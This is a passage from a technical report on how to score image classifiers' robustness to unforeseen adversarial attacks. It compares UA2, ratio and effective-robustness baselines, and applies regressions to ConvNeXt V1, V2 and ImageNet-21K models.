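Here $P$ stands for one attack at one strength. The models did reasonably well on average, but in the worst case all did worse than random guessing.

The average version resembles UAR, but UAR adds up the accuracies first and divides once, while the competitiveness ratio divides at every strength and then averages. The order matters when a reference accuracy is close to zero. In ImageNet-UA, the reference accuracies for JPEG are 85.0, 83.2, 79.3, 72.8, 34.8 and 1.1. A model with an accuracy of 1.1% at all six strengths has a UAR of 1.9. Dividing at each strength would give it 18.1, because it matches the reference at the last strength, where adversarial training fails too. Kang and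 colleagues describe their normalization as "stable", and this example shows one benefit of summing first.

Dividing by a constant for each attack also changes little on the 2023 results. A rough stand-in for $\mathrm{acc}^*$ is the best accuracy under each attack among the ten models in the main table, such as 52.6% for JPEG and 17.2% for Pixel. The true reference would be higher, because none of these models trained on the attacks. Dividing each accuracy by the constant for its attack and averaging gives 0.78 for DINOv2, 0.69 for the adversarially trained ViT-base and 0.58 for ConvNeXt-V2-large. All ten models stay in the same order as under UA2.

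Dai and colleagues' other score, the stability constant, measures how abruptly accuracy changes between an attack the developer trained against and another of similar difficulty. It can't be used for ordinary pretrained classifiers, because their developers didn't train against any attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the best-known leaderboard in the field, doesn't normalize its scores. It reports robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. In practice, it runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly, so an image counts as an error if any attack succeeds. This is stricter than averaging accuracy across the attacks, and it suits attacks that all search the same set of allowed changes. For ordinary image corruptions, which involve no search, *RobustBench*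 reports average accuracy.

RobustBench lists clean accuracy next to robust accuracy but doesn't calculate a comparison between them. It also marks models trained with extra data, because such data "gives a clear advantage" in both clean and robust accuracy. For judging pretraining, the two accuracies and the extra-data mark are more useful than any single score, since dividing one accuracy by the other discards information that a later analysis might need.

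### Scores that use the model's own clean accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that an attack turns into errors. If images that were wrong at first stay wrong under attack, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A,f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon,f)}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, so each score can be calculated from the other. A model that labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and still labels 20 of those correctly under attack, has a ratio of 0.25 and a success rate of 75%. Since the denominator is the same for all attacks, the average ratio over the eight core attacks is UA2 divided by clean accuracy.

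The assumption that misclassified images stay misclassified under attack holds when the attack searches for errors, because the search already starts from one and isn't designed to correct it. The assumption can fail for random distortions. For example, unoptimized JPEG corrected a few of the adversarially trained Swin-small's errors. The ratio then exceeds 1, which would imply an impossible negative success rate.

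*RoBIC* (2021) reports that most robustness benchmarks measure a success rate within a fixed distortion limit, and criticizes these limits as arbitrary. Its alternative, the half-distortion, doesn't require one. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy doesn't make the limit less arbitrary.

ImageNet-C, a suite of 15 ordinary corruptions such as noise at five severities each, has one score of each kind. Both work with error rates, so lower is better. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the corruption error for corruption $c$ is

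$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})},$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$ and AlexNet is an early convolutional network. The mean over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, is mCE. Like UAR, it divides by constants from an old network, although AlexNet is a weak reference rather than a strong one. The constants can also vary with how researchers prepare the images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C and reports the plain average error alongside mCE.

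The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's own clean error:

$$\mathrm{RelativeCE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet}) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})\right)}.$$

The relative score measures how much accuracy a network loses, so a network that makes many errors on clean images and few more on corrupted ones gets an excellent score. This can reverse a conclusion about progress. ResNet-50 clearly improves on AlexNet in mCE, with 76.7 against the 100 that AlexNet has by definition. But *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) concludes from the relative scores that robustness "in itself declined from AlexNet to ResNet".

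A useless program that gives every image the same label gets a perfect result on all the scores that use clean accuracy. It is right on only 0.1% of a balanced test set with 1,000 classes, but no attack can change its answers, so its ratio is 1 and its attack success rate and relative corruption error are both 0.

### The same models in a different order

The 2023 results show how much the choice matters. The last two columns are this report's own calculations from the clean accuracy and UA2 that Kaufmann and colleagues published. "Loss" is clean accuracy minus UA2, the same kind of subtraction used in relative corruption error.

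| Model | Clean (%) | UA2 | Ratio | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 27.7 | 0.32 | 58.4 |
| ViT-base, trained against L-infinity attacks | 76.8 | 25.8 | 0.34 | 51.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, with ImageNet-21K | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.22 | 68.1 |
| Swin-base | 85.3 | 15.2 | 0.18 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 attacks | 56.1 | 13.9 | 0.25 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.02 | 74.5 |

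DINOv2, which was pretrained without adversarial training, ranks above the adversarially trained ViT-base on UA2 but below it on the ratio. The same is true of ConvNeXt-V2-large, also pretrained without adversarial training, and the adversarially L2-trained ResNet-50. Among the ten models in the main results, that ResNet-50 ranks seventh on UA2, fourth on the ratio and first on the loss.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the first reversal. DINOv2 would need a UA2 of 28.9 to match the ViT-base's ratio, 1.2 points more than it has, and the scores of the two ResNet-50s tested with several random seeds varied far less than that. (A weak attack search is a more serious concern for DINOv2.)

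The raw score is the better guide for someone choosing a classifier to use under attack. Out of 100 attacked images, ConvNeXt-V2-large gets about 19 right on average and the L2-trained ResNet-50 about 14. The ResNet-50 had fewer correct answers to lose, but that hardly helps the user. The ratio measures only how likely a correct answer is to stay correct under attack.

### The ceiling and the trend

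A model's accuracy under attack normally can't exceed its clean accuracy, so a model with 56% clean accuracy couldn't reach a UA2 of 60, however robust it was. The ratio is a fair correction for this limit because it measures the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps under attack.

Even this correction has a bias, because each model's ratio is computed on a different set of images, the ones it labels correctly without an attack. Suppose a weak model labels 56 of 100 images correctly, and still labels 14 of those correctly under attack, a ratio of 0.25. A better model has the same results on those 56 images and also labels 30 harder ones correctly, but only three of the 30 under attack. Its ratio is 17/86, or 0.20, which is lower even though it does at least as well on every image, clean or attacked. Comparing the models only on images that both label correctly without an attack would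 avoid this bias, but requires results for individual images.

The ratio also fails to remove the trend across models. Suppose that, for models without large-scale pretraining, accuracy under attack follows a straight line $g(c) = a + bc$, where $c$ is clean accuracy. A model exactly on this line has the ratio

$$\frac{g(c)}{c} = b + \frac{a}{c}.$$

This ratio is the same for all models on the line only if $a = 0$, that is, if the line passes through the origin. With the invented values $a = -112$ and $b = 1.5$, a model with 76% clean accuracy has 2% accuracy under attack, a ratio of 0.03, and a model with 86% clean accuracy has 17%, a ratio of 0.20. The second ratio is more than seven times the first, although both models are exactly as robust as their clean accuracy predicts. If $a$ were positive, the ratio would fall as clean accuracy rose, and a pretrained model on the line would look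 less robust than a less accurate one.

The loss has a similar problem. On the same line it is $c - g(c) = (1-b)c - a$, which is constant only if $b = 1$, meaning that each additional point of clean accuracy adds exactly one point of accuracy under attack. Raw UA2 is constant along the line only if $b = 0$. Using any of these scores to judge pretraining therefore means assuming a slope or an intercept, when both can be estimated from models that had no large-scale pretraining.

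## How to compute what clean accuracy predicts

Let $\beta(c)$ be the accuracy under attack to expect from a classifier with clean accuracy $c$. The effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is its actual accuracy under attack minus this expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon,f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\right).$$

A classifier exactly as robust as its clean accuracy predicts has $\rho = 0$. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* introduced the measure for natural distribution shifts, where the second accuracy comes from newly collected photographs instead of attacked images. In its example, one classifier drops from 80% to 75% on the new photographs and another from 90% to 76%, so the second classifier's lead shrinks from ten points to one.

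The definition also splits the gain from pretraining. If $f$ has clean accuracy $c$ and its pretrained counterpart $f'$ has clean accuracy $c'$, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon,f') - \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon,f) = \left[\beta(c') - \beta(c)\right] + \left[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\right].$$

The first bracket is the part of the gain that clean accuracy predicts, and the second is the surplus.

A surplus alone doesn't make a model useful. One test in the 2020 study scores each model on its worst frame among about 20 neighboring video frames. Models trained against Lp attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of videos. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line because their clean accuracy had fallen so far.

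### Fitting the baseline

To estimate $\beta$:

1. Collect baseline models, such as the 78 ordinary ImageNet-1K classifiers in the 2020 study.
2. Measure both accuracies of each model.
3. Transform every accuracy $p$ with the logit, $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit a straight line with slope $w$ and intercept $b$ to the transformed values by least squares.
5. Convert the line back to accuracies, which gives $\beta(c) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\left(w\,\mathrm{logit}(c) + b\right)$.

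The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the converted curve can never leave that range. An untransformed line eventually will.

The fit can be almost perfect on natural shifts. Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.996 across 219 models on ImageNetV2, a new test set that repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, meaning that the line accounts for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy. Even networks trained on 1% of the data stayed on the line for a similar remake of CIFAR-10's test set.

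Pretrained models sometimes deviate from the line that relates clean accuracy to accuracy under natural shifts. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet-pretrained networks fell on the same line as other models for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but on a different line for wildlife photographs. In the 2020 study, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below. Pretraining on more data therefore did not reliably raise accuracy on natural shifts above the line, and the gains were small when it did.

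For some shifts, no line fits well enough to be useful. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. *Models Out of Line* (2022) concludes that no single metric, not even clean accuracy, predicts robustness across all models and shifts. Any report of effective robustness should therefore include the baseline's scatter, because a surplus of three points means little if ordinary models routinely differ from the line by five.

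### Which models and which axes

The baseline fit should leave out the models under test. Pretrained models tend to have the highest clean accuracies, and points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. Including them would tilt the line toward them and understate any robustness they have beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of models affects regressions on adversarially trained classifiers. As they removed weak models, R² fell considerably for several shifts, including fog and noise. The best models departed from the trend, and including many mediocre ones had made the fit look tighter. For networks trained against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the models they had trained themselves and those they had downloaded followed different lines under some unforeseen attacks, and removing either group improved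 the fit.

The choice of axes can change the answer even more. Suppose a baseline has two models, one with 70% clean accuracy and 1% accuracy under attack, the other with 80% and 5%. A pretrained model has 87% clean accuracy and 15% accuracy under attack. These numbers are invented, but the low accuracies under attack are typical of undefended networks.

| Axes | Predicted accuracy under attack (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
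|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 7.8 | +7.2 |
| Probit | 15.1 | −0.1 |
| Logit | 20.3 | −5.3 |

The probit, which Miller and colleagues use, replaces the logistic curve with that of the normal distribution. On natural shifts, the choice between the two hardly matters because clean and shifted accuracies are usually both far from zero. Here their predictions differ by five percentage points, and a line fitted to the untransformed accuracies leads to the opposite conclusion from the logit. More baseline models would show which axes give the straightest trend, but if their accuracies under attack are all below 5%, the three curves may fit about equally well and still give different predictions at 87% clean accuracy.

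### Beyond the baseline's range

Highly accurate models without extra training data are scarce, so the prediction for a large pretrained model often lies beyond the baseline. The standard error of a fitted line's height at clean accuracy $c$ is

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(c-\bar{c})^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of baseline models, $\bar{c}$ their mean clean accuracy and $s$ the typical distance of a model from the line. With 20 models centered on 78% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the error is 2.7 times as large at 88% as at 78%.

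The greater risk is the formula's assumption that the trend stays straight. ImageNet-A, a natural test set, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 on ordinary images all do about as badly as guessing on ImageNet-A, while more accurate models improve steeply. The 2020 study had to fit separate lines on either side of this "knee". A line fitted only to the weaker models would have made every more accurate model look far more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. The UA2 trend also starts flat, so it carries the same risk.

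Li and colleagues extend their lines further, to a hypothetical ImageNet model with perfect accuracy under the attack it trained against, and predict that it would have 52% accuracy under unforeseen attacks. The best ImageNet model they list has 59.8% accuracy under its training attack, so they have no data for the last 40 percentage points of the line.

One remedy is to lower the pretrained models' clean accuracy into the baseline's range. A developer can stop fine-tuning early, or fine-tune on a fraction of ImageNet-1K, and record clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at each stage. The developer can then plot a curve for each kind of pretraining and compare it with the baseline at equal clean accuracy. These weakened models may differ from fully fine-tuned ones in other ways, but the comparison doesn't require guessing the shape of the trend.

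### Models with different training data

Clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K favors models trained on ImageNet-1K. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that this can reverse which models look more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of image-text pairs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when the prediction was based on ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line when it was based on accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC. Each group looked robust when the clean test set resembled the other group's training data, because unfamiliar data lowered its clean accuracy and therefore the prediction.

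Their solution uses both accuracies. With $x$ and $y$ for a model's accuracy on the two familiar test sets, the baseline becomes a plane:

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\left(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\right).$$

To fit the two-predictor baseline, the researchers trained models on each dataset alone and on mixtures, and labeled the image-text test sets by matching captions with ImageNet class names. For models trained on 15 million LAION pairs, accuracy on four shifted test sets exceeded the prediction by an average of 5.96 points with one predictor and 0.00 with two. The second predictor also improved the fit, raising R² from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R, which has drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet's objects.

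The problem is worst for zero-shot models. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K is fitted to the test distribution about as well as the models it is compared with. Fine-tuning also changes the results for CLIP-style models. After Shi and colleagues applied standard ImageNet fine-tuning to their LAION models, the average surplus was −1.3 points with one predictor and +2.0 with two.

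Their correction requires a test set from each model's training distribution, which nobody outside OpenAI can build for the original CLIP. A web-scale dataset may also already contain images like those in the shifted test set, so the test images may not be much of a shift for the model. Optimized attacks mostly avoid the second problem because they compute each distortion anew against the trained network.

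### Why optimized attacks are harder

In a natural-shift study, every model classifies the same photographs, but an optimized attack searches separately for the images that most mislead each model. Two models with equal clean accuracy can therefore face very different distortions, so there is less reason to expect accuracy under attack to fall on a line when plotted against clean accuracy.

The more immediate problem is that undefended models have almost no accuracy left to compare. Many Lp attacks reduce all of them to zero, as the medium JPEG attack of ImageNet-UA does for several networks. The logit of zero is minus infinity, so these models can't be plotted on logit axes. Models just above zero can be, but the logit scale greatly magnifies tiny differences between them. An increase from 1 correct image in 50,000 to 10 moves a model as far as an increase from 50% to 91%. The 2020 study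 also ran PGD attacks, but only at L-infinity strengths of 0.5/255 and 2/255. Attacks this weak leave undefended models with some accuracy to predict.

Adding adversarially trained models puts points in the upper part of the plot but destroys the trend, because adversarial training raises accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy. A straight line through two of Kaufmann and colleagues' models, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained against L2 attacks, slopes downward and predicts a UA2 of −5.3 for ConvNeXt-V2-large, which would give that model a surplus of 24.5 points. Both figures are calculated here from the published scores. A fit to a mixture of defended and undefended models has the same flaw to a lesser degree, since its slope depends on how many of each the researcher includes.

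Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate under natural shifts than its clean accuracy predicts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compared adversarially trained ResNets after accounting for their lower clean accuracy. Their accuracy on the ordinary corruptions of ImageNet-C followed clean accuracy closely, but their accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from odd angles, fell further than a linear relation with clean accuracy would predict.

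A usable baseline for the pretraining question contains only undefended models without large-scale pretraining, and only attacks under which those models keep some accuracy. ConvNeXt is a suitable family because the same architectures were trained with and without ImageNet-21K. It's also safer to fit each attack separately, because a single fit to UA2 mixes attacks that reduce every model to zero accuracy with others that leave some models at 40%. UA2 is a plain mean over the eight attacks, so the mean of the eight surpluses still equals UA2 minus the mean of the eight predictions.

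### Regressions across hundreds of robust models

In OODRobustBench, the largest study of this kind, Li and colleagues evaluated 706 classifiers, all but five of them trained for adversarial robustness. Most were CIFAR-10 models, and 56 were ImageNet models trained against L-infinity attacks at 4/255. The researchers tested each Lp-trained model on six attacks it hadn't been trained against. Two were Lp attacks with a larger limit or a different norm. Of the other four, ReColor changes colors, StAdv bends the image, and two are limited by a learned measure of how different two images look.

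Li and colleagues predict accuracy under unforeseen attacks from accuracy under the attack used in training, not from clean accuracy. Among CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, this works very well for the two other Lp attacks (R² of 0.98) and less well for average accuracy under the four non-Lp attacks (0.62). R² was close to zero for StAdv and one of the perceptual attacks. Each point gained under the training attack came with only a 0.37-point gain in average accuracy under the four non-Lp attacks.

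They also tried to predict accuracy under attack from clean accuracy, but they used shifted images and the familiar attack. They found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet, which they attribute to training methods trading off the two accuracies differently. In an extreme case from their CIFAR-10 collection, a model built to resist ordinary corruptions is 96.6% accurate on clean images but 1.0% accurate under an L-infinity attack.

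Clean accuracy predicts unforeseen robustness better within a more uniform group of models. The 20 robust ImageNet models that the paper lists individually have clean accuracies from 71.8% to 78.9%. A linear fit that predicts their mean accuracy under the six unforeseen attacks from their clean accuracy has a slope of 0.9 and an R² of 0.58. R² is 0.80 when the predictor is accuracy under the training attack. Both fits were calculated for this report from the paper's published table. They suggest that clean accuracy and unforeseen robustness can rise together when all the models have the same kind of defense. However, these 20 models are among the most robust available, and the relation could be different in a less select group.

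One comparison in the study is between large WideResNets with the same architecture, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, that differ only in the extra training data.

| Extra training data | Clean (%) | Training attack (%) | Unforeseen attacks (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 57.2 | 29.4 | −2.2 |
| Synthetic images | 88.7 | 66.2 | 33.7 | −2.1 |
| Real images | 91.1 | 66.0 | 34.0 | −1.7 |

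Real images added 4.6 points under unforeseen attacks. The model's better resistance to its training attack predicts 4.1 of those points, so the surplus grew by only 0.5. This gain came from adversarial training with more data, not ordinary pretraining, but it shows that a clear gain can be almost entirely predictable.

When model size increased from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, mean accuracy under unforeseen attacks on ImageNet rose from 13.7% to 17.2%, but effective robustness fell from −0.5 to −3.5 points. The larger network was much more accurate against the attack used in training (43.6% compared with 32.0%), so the baseline predicted a larger improvement than the one observed.

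A CIFAR-10 model trained with hypersphere embedding was 16.2 points above the line, while a model with similar accuracy from plain adversarial training was 1.9 points below it. A surplus this large is a reason to run stronger attacks before crediting the method.

### Scores that follow general capability

A robustness score may only restate accuracy, and AI safety benchmarks in general raise a similar concern. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of these benchmarks, correlates their scores with general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlate highly with both capabilities and training compute, so developers could present ordinary capability improvements as progress in safety. The paper recommends research goals that can be separated empirically from general capability.

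The correlation there is used to judge a benchmark, whereas effective robustness is used to judge a single model. Scores on a benchmark can correlate strongly with clean accuracy even when some models are exceptions to the trend. A correlation of 0.9, for instance, leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, and a single kind of pretraining could account for much of it. The correlation also depends on which models are sampled. ImageNet-UA scores would closely track clean accuracy across ordinary networks of increasing quality, but much less closely in a sample with many adversarially trained networks.

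### Shared causes

The 2020 study calls clean accuracy a "confounder" in robustness comparisons, but it isn't one in the statistical sense. A confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome, as when sicker patients are more likely to receive a drug and also more likely to die. Here the treatment is pretraining, which changes clean accuracy rather than being influenced by it.

Pretraining might give a network better features, such as a more reliable representation of an object's shape, that improve its accuracy on both clean and attacked images. If a given improvement in features adds $a$ points of clean accuracy and $b$ points of accuracy under attack, regardless of how the developer obtained it, then all models will lie on a line with slope $b/a$ and have an effective robustness of zero. Subtracting $\beta(c)$ therefore removes the $b$ points that pretraining added, even though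 pretraining did cause them.

This objection is correct, and it limits what the calculation can show. A surplus of zero matters to someone who could get the same clean accuracy from a better architecture or longer training, but someone deciding only whether to use a pretrained model needs the total gain in robustness.

There is some evidence that the trend comes from shared features rather than from accuracy itself. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar images do worse on shifted ones. This couldn't happen if accuracy itself brought robustness. The usual upward line presumably holds because ordinary models learn broadly similar features, and pretraining that teaches different ones could put a model above or below it.

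Some factors also raise clean accuracy without improving robustness. For example, DINOv2's curated training images may raise its clean accuracy partly by making the model familiar with the style of ImageNet's test set. If this familiarity added two points of clean accuracy where the baseline rises by 1.5 points per point of clean accuracy, the model's effective robustness would fall by three points even though its accuracy under attack stayed the same.

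## What ImageNet-21K and masked-image pretraining add on ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues credit scale, data augmentation and pretraining with improving unforeseen robustness. Their evidence on pretraining comes mainly from comparing two generations of ConvNeXt. At equal size, the newer generation has a much higher UA2 but also higher clean accuracy. They didn't fit a trend to test whether the gain in UA2 is larger than clean accuracy predicts. The regressions below are new and use their published scores.

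### From ConvNeXt V1 to V2

Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNeXt V2*, made two changes to the original network. The first is a stage of masked-image pretraining before the usual training with labels:

1. Remove 60% of the image's 32 × 32-pixel patches at random.
2. Run the network on the visible pixels only. Sparse convolutions, which skip the empty areas, keep it from picking up information about the hidden patches.
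3. Have a small decoder reconstruct the missing patches.
4. Compute the mean squared error on those patches and update the weights.

This stage uses only the ImageNet-1K training images. The network goes through them up to 1,600 times, so it gets far more training but no new data. Any robustness that V2 gains this way is therefore not evidence about the effect of dataset size.

The second change is a layer called global response normalization. When Woo and colleagues applied masked pretraining to the original ConvNeXt, many of its feature channels went dead or became copies of one another. The new layer makes channels compete. If $X_i$ is the map of activations in channel $i$ and there are $C$ channels, the layer's output is

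$$X_i + \gamma\, X_i\, \frac{\|X_i\|_2}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_j \|X_j\|_2} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. With a positive $\gamma$, a channel with twice the average strength gets twice the average boost.

Kaufmann and colleagues identify the models by parameter count. The counts and clean accuracies match those that Woo and colleagues list for the Tiny, Base and Large models without ImageNet-21K, so the 198-million-parameter model is the Large one.

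| Size | V1 clean (%) | V1 UA2 | V2 clean (%) | V2 UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (28M) | 82.1 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 9.8 |
| Base (89M) | 83.8 | 9.7 | 84.9 | 14.9 |
| Large (198M) | 84.3 | 10.6 | 85.8 | 19.1 |

V2 leads V1 by 4.7, 5.2 and 8.5 points in UA2, and by only 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 points in clean accuracy. However, UA2 also rises steeply with clean accuracy among the V1 models.

### The V1 trend and V2's distance from it

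The V1 models make a natural baseline because they had neither extra data nor adversarial training. A straight line through them takes four steps.

1. Average the three models: 83.4% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 8.47.
2. Subtract the averages. The deviations in clean accuracy are −1.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and those in UA2 are −3.37, 1.23 and 2.13.
3. Multiply the paired deviations, add them up and divide by the sum of the squared deviations in clean accuracy. The slope is 6.79 / 2.66 = 2.55, so each point of clean accuracy goes with about two and a half points of UA2.
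4. Predict each V2 model from its clean accuracy. For the Large, 8.47 + 2.55 × 2.4 = 14.6. Its actual UA2 is 19.1, which leaves a surplus of 4.5.

For the logit version, transform all the accuracies first. The V1 models then lie at (1.523, −2.924), (1.643, −2.231) and (1.681, −2.132), and the fitted line is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{UA2}) = 5.20\,\mathrm{logit}(c) - 10.83,$$

with both accuracies as fractions. The V2 Large has a clean logit of 1.799, so the prediction is about −1.48, or a UA2 of 18.6. The surplus shrinks to 0.5.

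The first and third rows of the table show these two fits. The second row uses the probit transformation from the previous section, and the last two add one more undefended network, trained without extra data, to the logit baseline. CutMix, in the last row, is a data augmentation method that pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion.

| Baseline | V2 Tiny | V2 Base | V2 Large |
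|---|---|---|---|
| V1, straight line | +2.4 | +2.6 | +4.5 |
| V1, probit | +2.7 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| V1, logit | +2.8 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| V1 and ordinary ResNet-50, logit | +2.4 | +2.9 | +3.9 |
| V1 and ResNet-50 with CutMix, logit | +1.7 | +4.9 | +8.0 |

Estimates of the Large model's surplus range from almost nothing to 8 points. Clean accuracy predicts 3.8 points of its 8.5-point lead over the V1 Large on the straight line, and 7.6 points on the V1 logit curve. Both fits pass within half a point of all three V1 models, so the V1 results can't be used to determine which is right.

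At ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 76.1%, the straight line predicts a UA2 of −10.2, which is impossible, while the logit curve predicts 0.8, fairly close to the actual 1.6. The trend therefore has to bend somewhere below the V1 models. The logit curve may still be inaccurate above them, and adding ResNet-50 to the fit flattens the curve enough to restore most of the Large's surplus.

Only the V2 Tiny has a clean accuracy within the V1 range of 82.1% to 84.3%, so its surplus can be estimated without extrapolation. Its surplus is also the most stable, at between 1.7 and 2.8 points. This is the best single piece of evidence that V2 is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts, but it is a small gap in one model.

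Fitting all six ConvNeXt models together, with a common slope and a constant gap between the generations, uses more of the data and gives a gap of 2.7 points on the untransformed scale (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.9). On the logit scale, the gap corresponds to 2.6 points for a model with a UA2 of 10, but the interval just includes zero. Both intervals also assume that the models are independent draws from a population, which isn't true of three sizes of one architecture.

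The uncertainty is greater with the V1 models alone. Fitting two parameters to three data points leaves one degree of freedom, so even if the trend is linear, the 95% prediction interval for the Large model is 8.1 to 21.1. A surplus of a few points is the most likely reading, but three data points are too few to confirm it.

### Masking or the new layer

Even if V2's surplus is real, it may not come from the pretraining, because V2 also adds a new layer. Woo and colleagues measured how each change affects clean accuracy. On the Large network, masked pretraining alone raises it from 84.3% to 84.4%, the new layer alone raises it to 84.5%, and the two together raise it to 85.8%. Most of the gain appears only when the changes are combined, so dividing it between them makes little sense.

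Kaufmann and colleagues' tables don't include the intermediate models, whose robustness scores would be very informative. The original Large network, the version with only masked pretraining and the version with only the new layer are the same size and have almost the same clean accuracy. If the version with masked pretraining had a clearly higher UA2 than the other two, we could attribute the difference to pretraining without extrapolating a trend.

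The original ConvNeXt models also trained with labels for 300 passes over ImageNet-1K, while the V2 Base and Large did so for only 100, after the masked stage. It's hard to say which way this difference affects UA2.

### The same network with ImageNet-21K

One fairly direct test of data scale compares the V2 Large with and without ImageNet-21K. Woo and colleagues found that adding the dataset raised the model's clean accuracy from 85.8% to 87.3% at the same image resolution. The model labeled "IN-1K+22K" in Kaufmann and colleagues' main results has the same 87.3% clean accuracy. Its UA2 is 19.2, compared with 19.1 for the model without the larger dataset.

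Pretraining on about 13 million extra labeled images added 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.1 points of UA2. The UA2 gain is no larger than the variation between random seeds for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Effective robustness therefore fell. The straight V1 line predicts 18.4 at 87.3% clean accuracy, so the surplus drops from 4.5 to 0.8 points. The V1 logit curve predicts 30.9, which puts the model 11.7 points below the trend. Under all five baselines in the table above, the surplus falls by between 2.1 and 12.2 points. The size of the drop is unreliable because 87.3% is far outside the range of the baselines, but its direction isn't in doubt, since any trend that rises appreciably between 85.8% and 87.3% predicts a gain that didn't happen.

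The objection from shared causes has no force here, because in this pair there is hardly any total gain for the subtraction to hide.

There is a more serious objection. The two models differ in more than their data:

| | Without ImageNet-21K | With ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining | yes | yes |
| Labeled training on ImageNet-21K | none | 90 passes, with Mixup and CutMix |
| Labeled training on ImageNet-1K | 100 passes, with Mixup and CutMix | 30 passes, without either |

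Mixup blends two whole images and their labels. Mixup and CutMix both raise the UA2 of a ResNet-50, so the second model may have lost some robustness by finishing its training without them, and its extra data may have offset that loss. A fair test would use the same augmentation in the last training stage of both models. This comparison shows only that the standard ImageNet-21K recipe didn't help this network on ImageNet-UA; the extra images themselves may still be useful.

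An unchanged average can also hide changes under individual attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues' tables give the eight separate accuracies only for the model with ImageNet-21K, though an appendix has charts of each attack across the ConvNeXt-V2 sizes. The closest network without the larger dataset in their main results is the V2 Huge, which has more than three times as many parameters. Its UA2 is 17.7, only 1.5 points lower, but the two differ a lot from attack to attack:

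| Model | Elastic | Wood | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Pixel | Snow | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Large, with ImageNet-21K | 39.1 | 34.4 | 21.4 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| V2 Huge, ImageNet-1K only | 42.5 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 22.2 |

Both have 0.0% under JPEG. The Large leads by 13.2 points under Wood and 8.9 under Pixel, but trails by 8.2 under Kaleidoscope. The larger dataset might improve resistance to some distortions and weaken it to others, but model size and training recipe could explain the pattern equally well.

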